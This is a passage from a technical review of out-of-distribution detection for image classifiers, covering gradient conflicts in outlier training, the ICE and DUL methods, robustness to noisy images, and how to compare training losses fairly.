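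To see whether feature geometry accounts for such changes, they measured eight aspects of neural collapse in each network and tested whether networks with similar geometry also had similar rankings of the 22 scores. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the training objective and architecture. It was still between 0.32 and 0.59 after they controlled for ID performance, so accuracy alone does not explain the link.

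The study also used these measurements to choose scores for a new network. A predictor fitted on VGG-13 networks picked about eight of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18, without seeing any OOD data. If the user then picks the best score on that list, the average shortfall from the best available result is 55% to 80% smaller than when always using the strongest single score. On 47 ImageNet networks, a random list of the same length did about as well. Feature geometry can therefore guide the choice of detector between similar networks, but not reliably across other architectures and datasets. The study did not include supervised contrastive training, so it doesn't show which scores suit CIDER or PALM.

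### Conflicting gradients in outlier training

One explanation for the loss of accuracy in training with outliers is that the outlier term can conflict with what classification requires, as Wu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection* (AAAI 2023). They are a different team from the one that proposed the separation loss.

When a classifier assigns an outlier probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 across three classes, Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to assign one third to each. The gradient of its loss with respect to the logits is about 0.34, −0.09 and −0.24, so gradient descent lowers the first logit and raises the other two. Wu, Jiang and colleagues object that only a correct class should have its logit raised, and an outlier has no correct class.

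They find a related conflict in an energy-based loss, which lowers all logits for outliers and raises them all for ID images. For an ID image with the same probabilities and the first class correct, the cross-entropy gradient for the second logit is 0.24, which lowers the logit. The energy term's gradient is −0.24, which raises it. With a weight of 0.1 on the energy term, the combined gradient is 0.22, so training still lowers the wrong class's logit almost as much. The usual form of this loss also switches the energy term off once an ID image's energy is low enough.

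Conflicts between logits on different images don't necessarily harm classification. They matter when they pull shared network weights in opposite directions. A small training step of size $\eta$ on $L+\lambda R$ changes cross-entropy by about

$$-\eta\left(\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2+\lambda\,\nabla L^\top\nabla R\right).$$

If the gradients of cross-entropy and the outlier loss are $(1,0)$ and $(-4,3)$, a training step changes cross-entropy by $-\eta(1-4\lambda)$ to first order. Cross-entropy still falls when $\lambda=0.1$, though more slowly than without the outlier loss, and it rises when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. At a minimum of cross-entropy, $\nabla L$ is zero, so the first-order change is zero and only a second-order increase remains. This suggests that outlier training should do less harm when it starts from a network that already classifies well.

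Wu, Jiang and colleagues also describe how Outlier Exposure can give an outlier the same features as a class. In the earlier example with classes centred at $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, an outlier at $(6,0)$ has nearly all its probability on class A. Outlier Exposure moves it left, through the centre of class A, towards the boundary between the classes. At the centre, the network has to give a confident prediction for the class and an uncertain one for the outlier, even though their features are the same.

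Their own method, ICE, pushes outliers away from the nearest class. It replaces the final linear layer with scores based on Mahalanobis distance, using a learned centre for each class and a shared learned covariance. With $d_{\min}^2$ for the squared distance to the nearest centre, the outlier loss is

$$-\log\left(1-e^{-d_{\min}^2}\right).$$

This falls from 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 to 0.02 at 4. A second term pulls each ID example towards its own centre.

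The table gives ID accuracy in percent for a wide residual network. The fine-tuned networks started from a trained classifier and trained for ten more epochs, while the others trained with outliers from the beginning, for 100 epochs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-100, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without outliers | – | 95.11 | 76.01 |
| Outlier Exposure | 95.23 | 94.88 | 75.82 |
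| Energy loss | 95.88 | 94.13 | 75.75 |
| ICE | 96.02 | 96.38 | 77.74 |

On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure and the energy loss reduced accuracy only when training started from scratch, as expected from the argument about gradients. But the fine-tuned networks also trained for ten extra epochs at a low learning rate. Training the ordinary classifier for the same ten extra epochs without outliers would show how much of their accuracy came from the extra training.

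ICE was the most accurate in every column. On CIFAR-100 it was 2 points more accurate than the energy loss, with about the same average AUROC (90.9% compared with 90.7%). Tests of its separate parts didn't show a single cause for the higher accuracy. Using the Mahalanobis layer with the energy loss left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 94.0%. Switching to a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which avoids the conflicting gradients, raised it to 95.8%. Removing the pull towards the class centres from ICE lowered accuracy to 90.4% and AUROC from 99.2% to 74.0%.

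These results fit the gradient explanation, but Wu, Jiang and colleagues don't report the angle between the two gradients during training. Measuring this angle for several losses and comparing it with the later drop in accuracy would test the explanation more directly.

### Accuracy on noisy images

A network can keep its accuracy on clean test images and still become much less accurate on noisy ones. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Best of Both Worlds* that OOD detection methods often cause this loss. Outlier training makes the network uncertain about unfamiliar images, including noisy photographs of known classes.

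They support the argument with a lower bound on the cross-entropy for images with covariate shift. With $C$ for the number of classes and $L_{\text{OE}}$ for the Outlier Exposure loss on OOD test images, the bound is

$$L_{\text{shifted}}\ \ge\ A-\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{L_{\text{OE}}-\log C}\right]-2d.$$

$A$ does not depend on the trained network. The distance $d$ measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers of the same kind can differ between the two sorts of image. Better outlier training brings $L_{\text{OE}}$ closer to its minimum, $\log C$, which shrinks the middle term and raises the bound. If the excess $L_{\text{OE}}-\log C$ is 0.5 for every OOD image, the middle term is 1.0. Reducing the excess to 0.02 lowers the term to 0.2 and raises the bound by 0.8.

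The bound matters only if $d$ is small. Zhang, Feng and colleagues consider a small $d$ realistic because some OOD images closely resemble the known classes. The bound also applies to cross-entropy rather than accuracy, and a correct prediction can still have a high loss. For example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.92 when the first class is correct. The evidence that accuracy suffers therefore comes from their experiments.

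They measured accuracy on the ID test images with and without added Gaussian noise. The outliers were small versions of ImageNet images for the CIFAR networks, and images from the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes for ImageNet-200. All figures are percentages.

| ID data | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Without outliers | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
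| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy loss | 96.10 | 79.03 | 3.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.02 | 88.01 | 5.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Without outliers | 80.99 | 55.95 | 74.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 80.21 | 45.48 | 22.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy loss | 80.53 | 48.14 | 13.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | 81.30 | 56.27 | 12.49 |
| ImageNet-200 | Without outliers | 85.15 | 74.84 | 58.23 |
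| ImageNet-200 | Outlier Exposure | 84.92 | 74.75 | 53.62 |
| ImageNet-200 | Energy loss | 84.14 | 73.31 | 59.73 |
| ImageNet-200 | DUL | 85.65 | 75.59 | 49.14 |

On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points but noisy accuracy by almost 15. The drop in noisy accuracy depended on the choice of outliers, and was 7 points with images from 597 other ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-200, Outlier Exposure hardly changed noisy accuracy, but it also improved detection much less than on CIFAR-10.

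Zhang, Feng and colleagues then varied the weight on the outlier term for CIFAR-10. This is one of the few experiments that show the tradeoff between detection and accuracy at several weights.

| Outlier Exposure weight | Error on noisy images (%) | FPR95 (%) | Energy loss weight | Error on noisy images (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55 | 35.15 | 0 | 9.55 | 20.57 |
| 0.0005 | 13.58 | 8.36 | 0.0001 | 9.46 | 14.69 |
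| 0.005 | 15.48 | 6.37 | 0.001 | 10.32 | 13.54 |
| 0.05 | 17.97 | 5.71 | 0.01 | 16.43 | 8.15 |
| 0.5 | 18.53 | 5.60 | 0.1 | 24.38 | 6.11 |

As expected, the energy loss did little harm to accuracy at a small weight and more at a large one. A weight of 0.0001 lowered FPR95 by 6 points and left the error almost unchanged. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered FPR95 by only 2 more points and added 8 points of error. With Outlier Exposure, increasing the weight also brought much smaller improvements in FPR95, but even the smallest weight added 4 points of error. Without outliers, the error is 9.6% here but 12.7% in the main results, so results can be safely compared only within each table.

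DUL, Zhang, Feng and colleagues' method, avoids the conflict by separating two kinds of uncertainty. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean gives the predicted probabilities, and a larger sum of the parameters concentrates it more tightly around that mean. The parameters $(90,5,5)$ and $(1.8,0.1,0.1)$ both predict the first class with 90% probability, but the second set gives a much less concentrated distribution, which represents greater uncertainty.

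During fine-tuning, DUL spreads out this distribution for outliers, while another loss term keeps their predicted probabilities the same as before. The detector can then flag an unfamiliar input without changing the predicted class. Accuracy on noisy inputs stayed at or slightly above its original level on all three datasets.

The same constraint conflicts directly with the Outlier Exposure loss. When the two were combined on CIFAR-10, noisy accuracy recovered from 72.6% to 87.4%, but FPR95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. The energy loss with the constraint reached 87.5% noisy accuracy with an FPR95 of 6.2%, although clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 95.2%.

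The theory covers softmax confidence and, more loosely, energy, but not distance scores. Distance scores could still have a related problem, because a loss that makes features more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs may let noise move a known object farther from its class, while one that makes features less sensitive may let more OOD inputs land inside a class. The experiments applied the Mahalanobis score only to networks trained without outliers, so they don't show how either change would affect it.

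Other results suggest that accuracy and detection can improve together. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting on ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5%. It also raised near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% with SHE, a score that compares features with stored patterns for each class. Both results remain far below those without covariate shift.

### A fair comparison of losses

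Most published comparisons change several things along with the loss. CIDER was slightly more accurate than cross-entropy, but it also had a longer training schedule. ELogitNorm's detection and accuracy results came from different training schedules. A fair test would use the same architecture, starting weights, augmentation and number of epochs for every loss. If one loss takes much longer per epoch, an additional comparison at equal computing time would show whether the extra time is worthwhile.

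Each loss also needs the same number of tuning attempts, on validation images that share no classes with the OOD test data. The control should be cross-entropy with $\lambda=0$, trained the same way. For a fine-tuning method, that means continuing to train the original classifier for the same number of epochs. Losses that use outliers should all use the same outliers.

Every network should then be tested with the same detectors, including the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores and softmax confidence. Testing both cross-entropy and the new loss with each score separates the effect of the loss from that of the detector. A single detector would not be enough, because it might happen to suit the features that one loss produces. Some methods, such as CIDER, have no final classification layer. Training the same kind of linear classifier on every network's frozen features would make their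 accuracies comparable with the others.

Comparing losses takes several runs because the differences in accuracy are small. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Genç and colleagues, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points. For two losses with $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference is then $0.4\sqrt{2/n}$. Two standard errors are about 0.65 points with three runs and 0.5 with five. If three runs show no drop in accuracy, a real drop of half a point is therefore still possible.

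The most useful result would be a curve of accuracy against detection, with one point for each value of $\lambda$. Suppose two added terms gave these invented results on the same network, which has 77.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 80.0% when trained with cross-entropy alone.

| Added term | Weight | ID accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 76.9 | 82.0 |
| First | 0.1 | 76.0 | 82.5 |
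| Second | 0.01 | 76.5 | 81.5 |
| Second | 0.1 | 75.0 | 85.0 |

The second term's best AUROC is 2.5 points higher than the first's, but an engineer who can give up at most half a point of accuracy would do better with the first. The two terms have different scales, so comparing them at equal weights would be meaningless.

The curve should show near-OOD and far-OOD data separately, and accuracy on corrupted images as well as clean ones. Reporting AUROC against correctly classified ID images alone also helps, because it removes the arithmetical effect of lower accuracy. Anyone who plans to reuse the features for other tasks should measure transfer too, since tighter classes can make features less useful for new tasks. Three losses at five weights with five runs each would take 75 training runs, which is manageable for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR. Runs on ImageNet-1K need much more compute, so a smaller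 set of weights and a few runs at the most promising ones may have to do.
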